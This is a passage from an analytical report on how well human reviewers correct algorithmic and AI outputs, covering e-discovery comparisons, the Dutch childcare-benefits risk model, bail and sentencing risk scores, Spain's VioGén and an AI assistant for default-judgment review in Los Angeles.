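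Two standard measures in this field are recall, the share of all responsive documents that a process finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are responsive. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared the tool aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. aiR reached 89% recall and 85% precision, but its results were more mixed when it sorted documents by legal issue.

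In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a larger comparison, using 45,004 documents from the US opioid litigation. One process used aiR, and the other used Relativity's active-learning software with a team of reviewers. An expert independently marked a random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of them as responsive, to provide the benchmark. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports the hours:

| | Language model | Ranking software and human team |
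|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Human time | 18 hours, one lawyer | 1,123 hours, 24 people |

Cormack and Grossman argue that the recall figures aren't comparable. Junior lawyers could reject documents that the ranking software had selected, but nobody could reject the language model's selections. Cormack and Grossman therefore recalculated recall with the same rule for both:

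| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the ranking software had sent 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to the team, and handing them all over would have given the other side a great deal of irrelevant material. A better comparison is with S-CAL, a ranking method that Cormack and Grossman trained on only 2,000 documents marked by the junior lawyers. S-CAL roughly matched the language model and let the user choose any balance between recall and precision, while aiR offered only two workable cut-offs. But Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL themselves, and the data come from a single legal matter.

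The order of reading seems to have had little to do with the 64% recall. The software had shown the junior lawyers almost all of the responsive documents, but they rejected 34% of those that the expert considered responsive.

The expert's view is also only one benchmark. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on 16–35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked responsive. Redgrave's expert later read the language model's reasons in 151 close calls and reclassified ten documents as responsive and six as "borderline". Cameron points out that nobody tested whether those reasons were right or merely persuasive.

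### US Social Security: quick approvals and checks before payment

The US Social Security Administration uses predictive models at two points in its disability process. When someone applies, one model identifies claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, and examiners at state agencies handle those first. This programme, Quick Disability Determinations, ranks claims by the chance of approval instead of the chance of error. The order can still be efficient, because an easy approval takes little time and ends the applicant's wait for money.

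The other model selects which of the examiners' approvals to review before payments start. The Social Security Act requires the agency to review at least half of the state agencies' disability insurance approvals and, where feasible, to choose those most likely to be wrong. Catching a mistaken approval at this stage spares the applicant a later demand for repayment. But the requirement doesn't cover refusals, so a person whom an examiner wrongly turned down may have to appeal.

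The backlog of disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 by March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025. Its *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) states that initial decisions now arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025. It also reports that a policy letting examiners decide some claims alone has sped up more than 150,000 cases since 2025.

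These figures cover the whole disability process, including staff productivity and changes in procedure, so they don't show how much the models contributed. They also don't measure accuracy. A shorter queue could reflect better ordering, faster reading or less careful reading.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The priority formula assumes that moving a file to the front for review does not harm the person it concerns. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows that this assumption can fail badly. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model at the centre of the scandal, which the tax authorities used to score benefit applications by their "risk of inaccuracy".

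From 2013 to the end of 2019, the benefits office ran the model every month, just before it paid childcare and rent benefits. The office sent the draft decisions with the highest scores to officials and withheld payment until an official had dealt with the file. The model never decided anyone's entitlement. According to the Dutch government's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, officials did about 92,000 of these reviews between 2014 and 2019, covering about 79,000 people.

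The people it selected for childcare reviews differed sharply from other recipients:

| Average for childcare benefits | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Had Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Had a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly work hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |

The model used Dutch nationality directly as an indicator. It also used the time since a person's citizen service number became active, as a measure of how long they had lived in the country. The median time was 2 years for the selected childcare applicants and 28 years for all recipients. For rent benefits, 31% of the selected group lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 7% of all recipients.

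The government's analysis partly explains this. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits, so they can face the largest repayments if something is wrong. A large possible overpayment raises $h$ in the formula. But that calculation leaves out the harm the review does to a single parent who can't pay the childcare bill while the payment is on hold.

Parents whose files were selected could face demands for documents, interrupted payments and labels associated with fraud, according to the news site BTW Media. The Dutch government accepts that selection may have led to disproportionate harm, because officials could find a small mistake that had large consequences. More careful ranking would not have fixed this, because an official could correctly spot a missing signature and still cause an unjust result if the penalty was too harsh for the mistake.

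The score also gave officials little help in deciding what to check. It combined many indicators and depended on how everyone else scored that month, and the government could not later isolate the effect of any one indicator. Some indicators were very weak signs of error. For rent benefits, the model considered whether the rent was divisible by 10, probably because that could mean the applicant had rounded it instead of copying it from the lease. The office also used the scores for other purposes, including choosing addresses for joint investigations and deciding whether to investigate suspected terrorist financing.

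The model was only part of a much larger failure. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory processing, including in the model's use of nationality, according to BTW Media. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law. A later committee held 40 public hearings and reported in February 2024 (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). It traced the affair to years of hardening fraud policy and to failures by the government, parliament and the courts. One cause was an uproar over benefit fraud by Bulgarians, which the press had exaggerated, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

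Risk ranking had seemed successful elsewhere in the same tax administration. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models to check* (2019) reported that new models had raised the share of checked returns that contained errors from 17% to 34%. This is useful evidence that the models found errors efficiently, but it does not show how inspectors treated the taxpayers they selected or how many errors remained in unchecked returns.

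### Auditing the cases nobody read

Reviewed cases can't show a system's overall error rate, because the workflow selects unusual ones. In the report's opening example, the model was wrong in 40% of the files that reviewers received but in 10% of all claims. If the unreviewed claims had contained 200 errors instead of 20, the reviewers' files would have looked the same.

Training a model only on reviewed cases can also reinforce a bias. The Dutch office kept adjusting its model using examples of correct and incorrect applications. If most examples of errors come from people the model has already selected, it learns little about errors among everyone else. The Dutch government's lessons from the affair include using random samples, control groups and regular feedback from the officials who handle the files.

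The remedy is to draw auto-cleared cases at random and have someone read them in full. By the Clopper–Pearson bound from the section on thresholds, an agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% ($1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$). A few errors raise the limit quickly:

| Errors found in 300 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
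| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The same sample works almost equally well for 8,000 auto-cleared cases or 8 million, but a 1% error rate means more wrong decisions in a larger caseload. An agency that auto-clears 80,000 claims a year could make nearly 800 wrong decisions and still find no errors in its audit. The sample also gives little information about small groups. To show that the rate is below 1% among applicants who write in Swahili, the agency would need to review about 300 of their cases.

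The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of only about 2% on the error rate. Auditors should therefore decide each case before seeing the model's output, and ideally without knowing whether it was auto-cleared. A legal duty to sample isn't enough by itself. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate found that tax officials gave randomly selected returns no extra attention.

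An audit of 300 cases takes 100 hours at 20 minutes a file, and most of the decisions will probably be right. The priority formula would put nearly all of these files at the back of the queue, because it counts only the errors that a reading might correct, not what the agency learns. The agency has to set aside hours for the audit, or urgent files will use them up. It also needs the power to reopen the wrong decisions that the audit finds.

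### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar audit, called an elusion test, when they stop a technology-assisted review. They draw a random sample from the documents that the software left unread and calculate the share that are responsive, which is the elusion rate. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a federal court in California approved a protocol in *James v. Cerebras* in July 2026 with a maximum elusion rate of 3% and a 95% confidence level for the sampling. A sample of 99 documents would be enough to support that ceiling if none of them were responsive.

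A low elusion rate can be misleading when responsive documents are rare. Across a set of research tasks that Cormack and Grossman describe, the median share of responsive emails was 0.6%. At that share, software that found no responsive emails would have an elusion rate of 0.6%, well below 3%, and a recall of zero. The rate is useful only alongside an estimate of how many responsive documents the process found.

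Even that estimate can be wrong if the lawyers sample only the unread pile. The ACEDS article, by the e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, gives a hypothetical review of five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Responsive documents, estimated from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked responsive | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not responsive | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

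The elusion rate is 2%. If the lawyers trust all the reviewers' marks, they will report a recall of 76% (250,000 of 330,000 responsive documents). But samples from all three piles show that the process found 225,000 of 605,000 responsive documents, or 37%. Reviewers had rejected far more responsive documents than the software had left unread.

Forrest advises plaintiffs, who have an interest in stricter tests, but real reviews show the same problem. In a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues, which the article cites, elusion tests put recall at 94% and 91% in two instances, while fuller samples put it at 65% and 55%. In the Redgrave study, the elusion test put recall at 100% for a process that had actually found 64% of the relevant documents. The missing documents were among those that people had rejected, not in the unread pile.

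Courts have begun to respond, but inconsistently. Judges in lawsuits over insulin prices and sexual assaults on Uber passengers required samples from all three piles. But in *Schulte*, Berman and colleagues report, the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency. A deficiency may be hard to identify without those estimates. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive.

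A benefits agency that audits only its auto-cleared claims has the same limitation. In the opening example, the audit could reveal the 20 errors that escaped review but not the 40 that reviewers read and failed to correct. To measure both kinds of error, auditors would also have to reread a random sample of the files that officials had reviewed.

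## Judges and officials who can override a risk score

Criminal courts and police forces have the longest record of people correcting algorithms in law. Judges and officers there have worked with risk scores for more than twenty years. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge usually sees the score with a recommendation and can override it. No case is cleared automatically, so the safeguard depends on how good the overrides are.

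### What the score predicts and what the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for US bail hearings, scores three risks: that the defendant will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend a bail decision.

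Most of these tools are weighted checklists that add up points, so they are much simpler than a language model. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies a Virginia tool in which being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times added only nine.

The scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, cites AUROC values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail tools. Virginia's tool had an AUROC of 0.579, so a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't only about 58% of the time. A more complex model built by Stevenson and Doleac reached 0.591, which suggests that the available facts don't predict reoffending very well.

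A judge may know things that the tool doesn't take into account. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. But a judge also picks up irrelevant signals and may be tired, so an override can add either useful information or just noise.

The judge may also have other aims. A sentence is partly a punishment, so a judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the prediction but think the person is less to blame. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law often allows the judge to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

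### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss their court date. Nobody can observe whether the 20 in jail would have appeared. The share of all 100 who would miss court if released could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if all 20 would have appeared, to 32%, if none would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. Researchers can avoid assuming that the two groups would behave alike by showing the judge the score in a random selection of cases, or by comparing strict and lenient judges in a court that assigns cases more or less at random.

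### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the first method in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. They analysed the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the PSA scores and recommendation in about half of these cases and decided without them in the rest. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything.

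A false positive here means cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, and a false negative means a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved. False negatives are visible but false positives aren't. Randomisation gets around this because the share of people who would have behaved should be the same in both groups. If $S$ is the share of all arrested people who received a signature bond and then behaved, the unknown share cancels out:

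$$\text{FP}_{\text{with score}} - \text{FP}_{\text{without score}} = S_{\text{without score}} - S_{\text{with score}}$$

For example, if 60% of one group and 58% of the other went home and behaved, the share of false positives must be 2 percentage points higher in the second group. The trial can show whether the score changed the number of false positives, but not how many there were in total.

The judge's decisions compare with the PSA's recommendations as follows:

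| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the recommendations 70% of the time when they hadn't seen them. Showing them the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so in most cases of agreement the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi incorrectly give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen.

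The score didn't significantly change the rate of either kind of error for any of the three risks. In cases where the tool recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge recognize when to reject it.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the recommendations had been binding. The trial had no such group, so they could calculate only upper and lower bounds, but the score alone clearly produced more false positives than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

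The trial has an important weakness. Only one judge took part, and saw the score only in even-numbered cases, according to Raji and Liu (2025) in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets a score in every other case may largely ignore it. A court that always provided the score might see a bigger effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe their data as interim. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, and tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

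### When judges override, are they right?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, or 18% of all its recommendations.

A strict judge and a lenient algorithm will have different error rates even if they agree about who is most dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those 83, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved by using differences between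 judges, some of whom had released almost everyone with a similar score.

At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, and for people with similar scores and records. The two groups of judges had similar experience and political affiliations, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their better decisions seem to have come from how they used information outside the score. Judges got most of this information from a written report, because they generally decided before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

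In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the serious warnings that pretrial officers had added to the report. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

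The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling, while the weaker ones relied more on monetary bail. The study treats a defendant who couldn't pay bail as detained, so some apparent overrides of a release recommendation may have been cases where the judge set bail that they expected the defendant to afford.

A court also couldn't use these results to decide which judges should keep the power to override. Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six, and most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which six.

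This study's results don't necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the score, because the two measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm *ranked* defendants. The Wisconsin comparison also included the tool's threshold for recommending cash bail, and the PSA's threshold was harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The tools and courts also differed, and the single Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good.

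### Virginia: leniency for the young

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The state wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk to probation or a shorter sentence. Judges made the final decision, although prosecutors influenced many sentences through plea deals.

According to a 2019 draft by Stevenson and Doleac, judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it didn't. The score still had some influence. People who scored just low enough for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

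The departures followed a pattern. The appendix to the published article compares defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, before the same judge. Its estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so judges who are lenient towards young defendants go against the score. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that these judges were simply making bad predictions. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame, and in a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. Many people would see these overrides as justified. The longer sentences for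 Black defendants are much harder to defend, and they remained even after the researchers controlled for their own, more detailed risk prediction.

The tool didn't detectably reduce reoffending or total incarceration. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores but longer for people with high ones, which may help reconcile the study with later research on more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendations substantially reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but that judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

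The score's influence also faded. The gap in sentences between people just above and just below the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but only 35–40% by 2017. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have decided the tool wasn't helping. In earlier research, one Virginia judge dismissed the scores by comparing them to the advice of psychics.

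### A recommendation as cover

Judges sometimes follow a risk score because it protects them from blame. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved.

Bail judges in Kentucky received lenient recommendations in some cases but not in others, which let the economist Albright measure the effect of the recommendations. They increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that they changed decisions even where the algorithm's prediction stayed the same, so the judges weren't just learning something new about the defendant. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can put part of the blame on the tool.

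Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had a similar effect. Sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average after the state introduced the score, even though it could only recommend longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them something to point to if a lenient sentence went wrong.

Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

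Judges can be selective about when they rely on a risk score to justify a decision. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large US criminal courts described sometimes citing scores to justify punitive decisions, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In both settings, an agency that counted only how often judges agreed with the tool would misunderstand how they were using it.

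### VioGén: officers who almost always accept

Spain's VioGén system is the best-known example of the opposite pattern. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer answers a standard set of questions about the case, and software calculates the risk of further violence. For most of its history, the system used five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection she receives, so a rating that is too low can leave her in danger.

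The Eticas Foundation's external audit of VioGén (2022) reported that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. They could raise a rating but not lower it, so the remaining 5% or so were increases. The restriction makes sense if the main fear is that an officer will dismiss a woman's account, but it also means that officers could not correct a rating that was too high. The 95% therefore includes any ratings they would have liked to lower.

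A 95% agreement rate doesn't prove that officers accept ratings blindly either. Officers supply the answers used to calculate the score, so it already includes much of what they have noticed. An officer who disagrees with a rating might also go back and change an answer, which wouldn't count as an override. To measure automation bias, researchers would need to know how often officers accepted a rating when other information showed it to be wrong.

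There is some evidence that officers have failed to raise ratings that were too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. Review failed to catch some serious underestimates, but these cases can't show how often that happens, because they include only women who died and some of the files may have contained nothing to alert the officer.

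In 2025 Spain moved to VioGén 2, which removed the "unappreciated" level and made "low" the minimum. This corrects one kind of underestimate for everyone without relying on an officer to notice it. The 95% figure is for the old version and may not apply to the new one.

### Blind acceptance or bad overrides?

Critics of human review worry that people accept whatever the machine recommends, and also that they reject good recommendations for bad reasons. These worries seem to conflict, but each has support in different places.

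| Setting | Departures from the recommendation | Quality of the departures |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin bail, one judge | 24.5% when the judge saw the score | No significant change in errors from seeing the score |
| Mid-Atlantic bail, 62 judges | 18% | Worse than the algorithm for about 90% of judges |
| Virginia sentencing | 56% of recommendations to divert | Mixed: leniency for the young, longer sentences for Black defendants |
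| VioGén, Spanish police | About 5%, all upwards | Unknown |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on risk-scoring tools. That is fair for the US judges who make up most of the research, but it shouldn't be extended to police officers or benefit officials. Judges are independent, and much of their work is disagreeing with people who make recommendations to them. A police officer works in a hierarchy and may have to explain to a superior why they overrode a score.

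Private information probably explains part of the difference. A judge receives a score that someone else calculated and also sees facts that the score leaves out. A VioGén officer has already entered the facts into the system and may have little to add. Benefit officials could be in either position, depending on whether they see anything beyond the file that the model processed.

A Spanish officer who accepts a low rating can blame the system if something goes wrong, while one who raises it commits colleagues to extra protection work. For judges, by contrast, the tool can deflect blame for either a lenient or a harsh decision, depending on what it recommends and whether an election is near.

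The mid-Atlantic judges spent only minutes on each case and still overrode nearly a fifth of the recommendations they received, which makes workload a less convincing explanation for why judges accept a risk score's recommendation. Time pressure may have made their overrides worse, since they had little chance to question anyone, but the study didn't test that.

General expertise doesn't explain the difference between the better and weaker judges, who had similar years of experience. The better judges knew which extra facts to use. That skill might be teachable, and Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they haven't tested whether such training works.

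The two worries also need different remedies, and a rule that helps with one can make the other worse. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Timid reviewers change 50 outputs and are right each time, leaving 50 wrong decisions. Confident reviewers change 180, correcting 60 errors but making 120 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 160 wrong decisions. An agency that judged reviewers by how often they overrode the model would prefer the second group. Encouraging more overrides makes sense only if the agency has checked that its reviewers' overrides are usually right.

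### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, which is to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding their own. Second, the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for vendors and agencies to shift blame to the official who signed off on the decision.

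Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision in question, and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine that justification before the agency went ahead. Green doesn't propose letting the algorithm decide without a human reviewer.

The mid-Atlantic study supports the first part of this argument but also partly counters it. If a tenth of the judges improve on the algorithm using facts that it lacks, a court could try to help other judges do the same. But a policy applies to every judge, and the average judge in that city made the decisions worse.

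In the Wisconsin trial, the judge did better than the score, so a binding score would have increased errors. Poor overrides are a reason to remove human discretion only if the algorithm's own recommendations are good enough, including where they switch from release to cash bail.

Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several other roles, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. A defendant may reasonably want a human to decide on their freedom even if the human is no more accurate than the algorithm. This is a reason to have a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge will reliably catch the algorithm's errors. A government that relies on judges to catch errors still needs evidence that they do.

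Green's demand for evidence mostly holds up against these replies, and it also applies to the decision to introduce a score. Dane County would struggle to justify the PSA as a way to reduce errors based on the interim results, because its judge made about as many errors with the score as without it.

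## Reviewers who check AI findings and drafts

A bail judge reviewing a risk score has one recommendation to accept or reject. Before an official can override a mistake in an AI-drafted refusal, they have to find it in several pages of fluent text, and it may be a single date, citation or inference.

### Errors in fluent text

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in the courts, distinguishes two kinds of error in legal drafts. Errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, appear in the text. Williams concludes that the only way to find an error of omission, like the dropped contract conditions described earlier, is to redo the work, because the text doesn't show what is missing. That is slightly too strong, because a specialist may notice at once that a leading case is missing, though an official who relies on the draft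 to learn the law won't.

In the disability claim from the section on flagging rules, the draft refusal could go wrong in several ways:

| Mistake in the draft | What finding it takes |
|---|---|
| It gives the wrong date for a payment | Opening the pay record |
| It cites a ruling that doesn't exist | Searching a legal database |
| It cites a real ruling for something the court never held | Reading the ruling |
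| It infers from a payment in April that the applicant was working | Knowing that the payment could be for unused holiday |
| It leaves out a second doctor's letter | Reading the whole file |

The first two checks are quick, and software can do much of the second. The others take longer and depend more on the reviewer's knowledge. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and wrong interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the case doesn't support it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes a brief that had only genuine citations but referred to an attorney's declaration that didn't exist.

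Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that lawyers' ordinary proofreading skills are poorly suited to catching AI errors. A person's factual error often comes with other signs of haste, such as a clumsy sentence, but a language model's wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as its right ones.

Checking only part of a draft gives limited protection against errors. If one of 40 factual statements is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of picking it. Checking all 40 at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, which may be more time than the draft saved.

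To decide how much checking is enough, a court would need to know how often a tool makes mistakes, how serious they are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often mistakes occur, and only for particular tools at one point in time. A study of debt cases in Los Angeles, published in the same month, provides some evidence on how likely reviewers are to catch mistakes.

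### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt-collection cases respond, so its staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time they are supposed to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

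The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts. Law students read each file independently at least three times, following guidelines written with the court's judges and attorneys, and the majority view prevailed. They concluded that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for example because the creditor had sued too late. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required the creditor to amend its papers in 32%. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

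The team then built a tool called the Default Assistant, which uses the language model GPT-4.1:

1. Software converts the court papers to text and splits them into pages.
2. For each part of each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages.
3. The model copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
4. Software looks for each quotation or table in the original papers and discards any that it can't find.
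5. The model uses what remains to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

The fourth step should stop the tool from inventing quotations, but the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real quotation or miss a page that the search didn't retrieve.

To test the tool, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review debt cases with or without it. Each student was to review 12 cases, taking at most ten minutes to decide whether each one met seven requirements. The analysis covers 204 reviews per group, or 408 in total. That is about half of the 792 reviews expected from 66 students with 12 cases each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

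Students who used the assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it. The exact gain was 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

### More defects found, or fewer false alarms?

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well the students caught defects, because most requirements were satisfied. The published precision and recall figures imply roughly the following counts, where a false alarm means that a student rejected a requirement the case had met:

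| Requirement | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit in time | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
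| Two others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67** | **75** | **145** | **77** |

The assistant raised the share of defects found from 75% to 84%, but about nine-tenths of the accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms is still useful, because they delay valid claims and waste staff time. But the students with the assistant made about 91 mistakes, slightly more than the 89 a student would have made by marking every requirement as satisfied without opening a file.

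Six of the eight additional defects they found concerned whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Worledge and colleagues describe this difference as "only one or two cases", but their table implies six reviews. On the same requirement, the assistant alone was slightly more accurate than the students using it (93% versus 91%), so the students must have rejected its correct advice at least a few times.

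The numbers in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, are small enough for modest changes in the data to reverse a result. In the May version, the audit covered 100 judgments and found 37 that needed amendment, four that the court should have reduced and four that it should have refused. The experiment had 217 reviews per group and found an accuracy gain of 4.9 points. With the assistant, detection fell on two requirements, from 75% to 67% for the debtor's address and from 82% to 76% for the balance. In the July version, which used slightly different data, detection of wrong balances rose from 79% to 86%. Neither version gives good evidence about any single requirement.

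The time limit may also have penalised the slower group. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so any defects in them counted as missed. The effect was probably small, though, because the average review without the assistant took less than six minutes (49 seconds for each of seven requirements).

### Did the students catch the assistant's mistakes?

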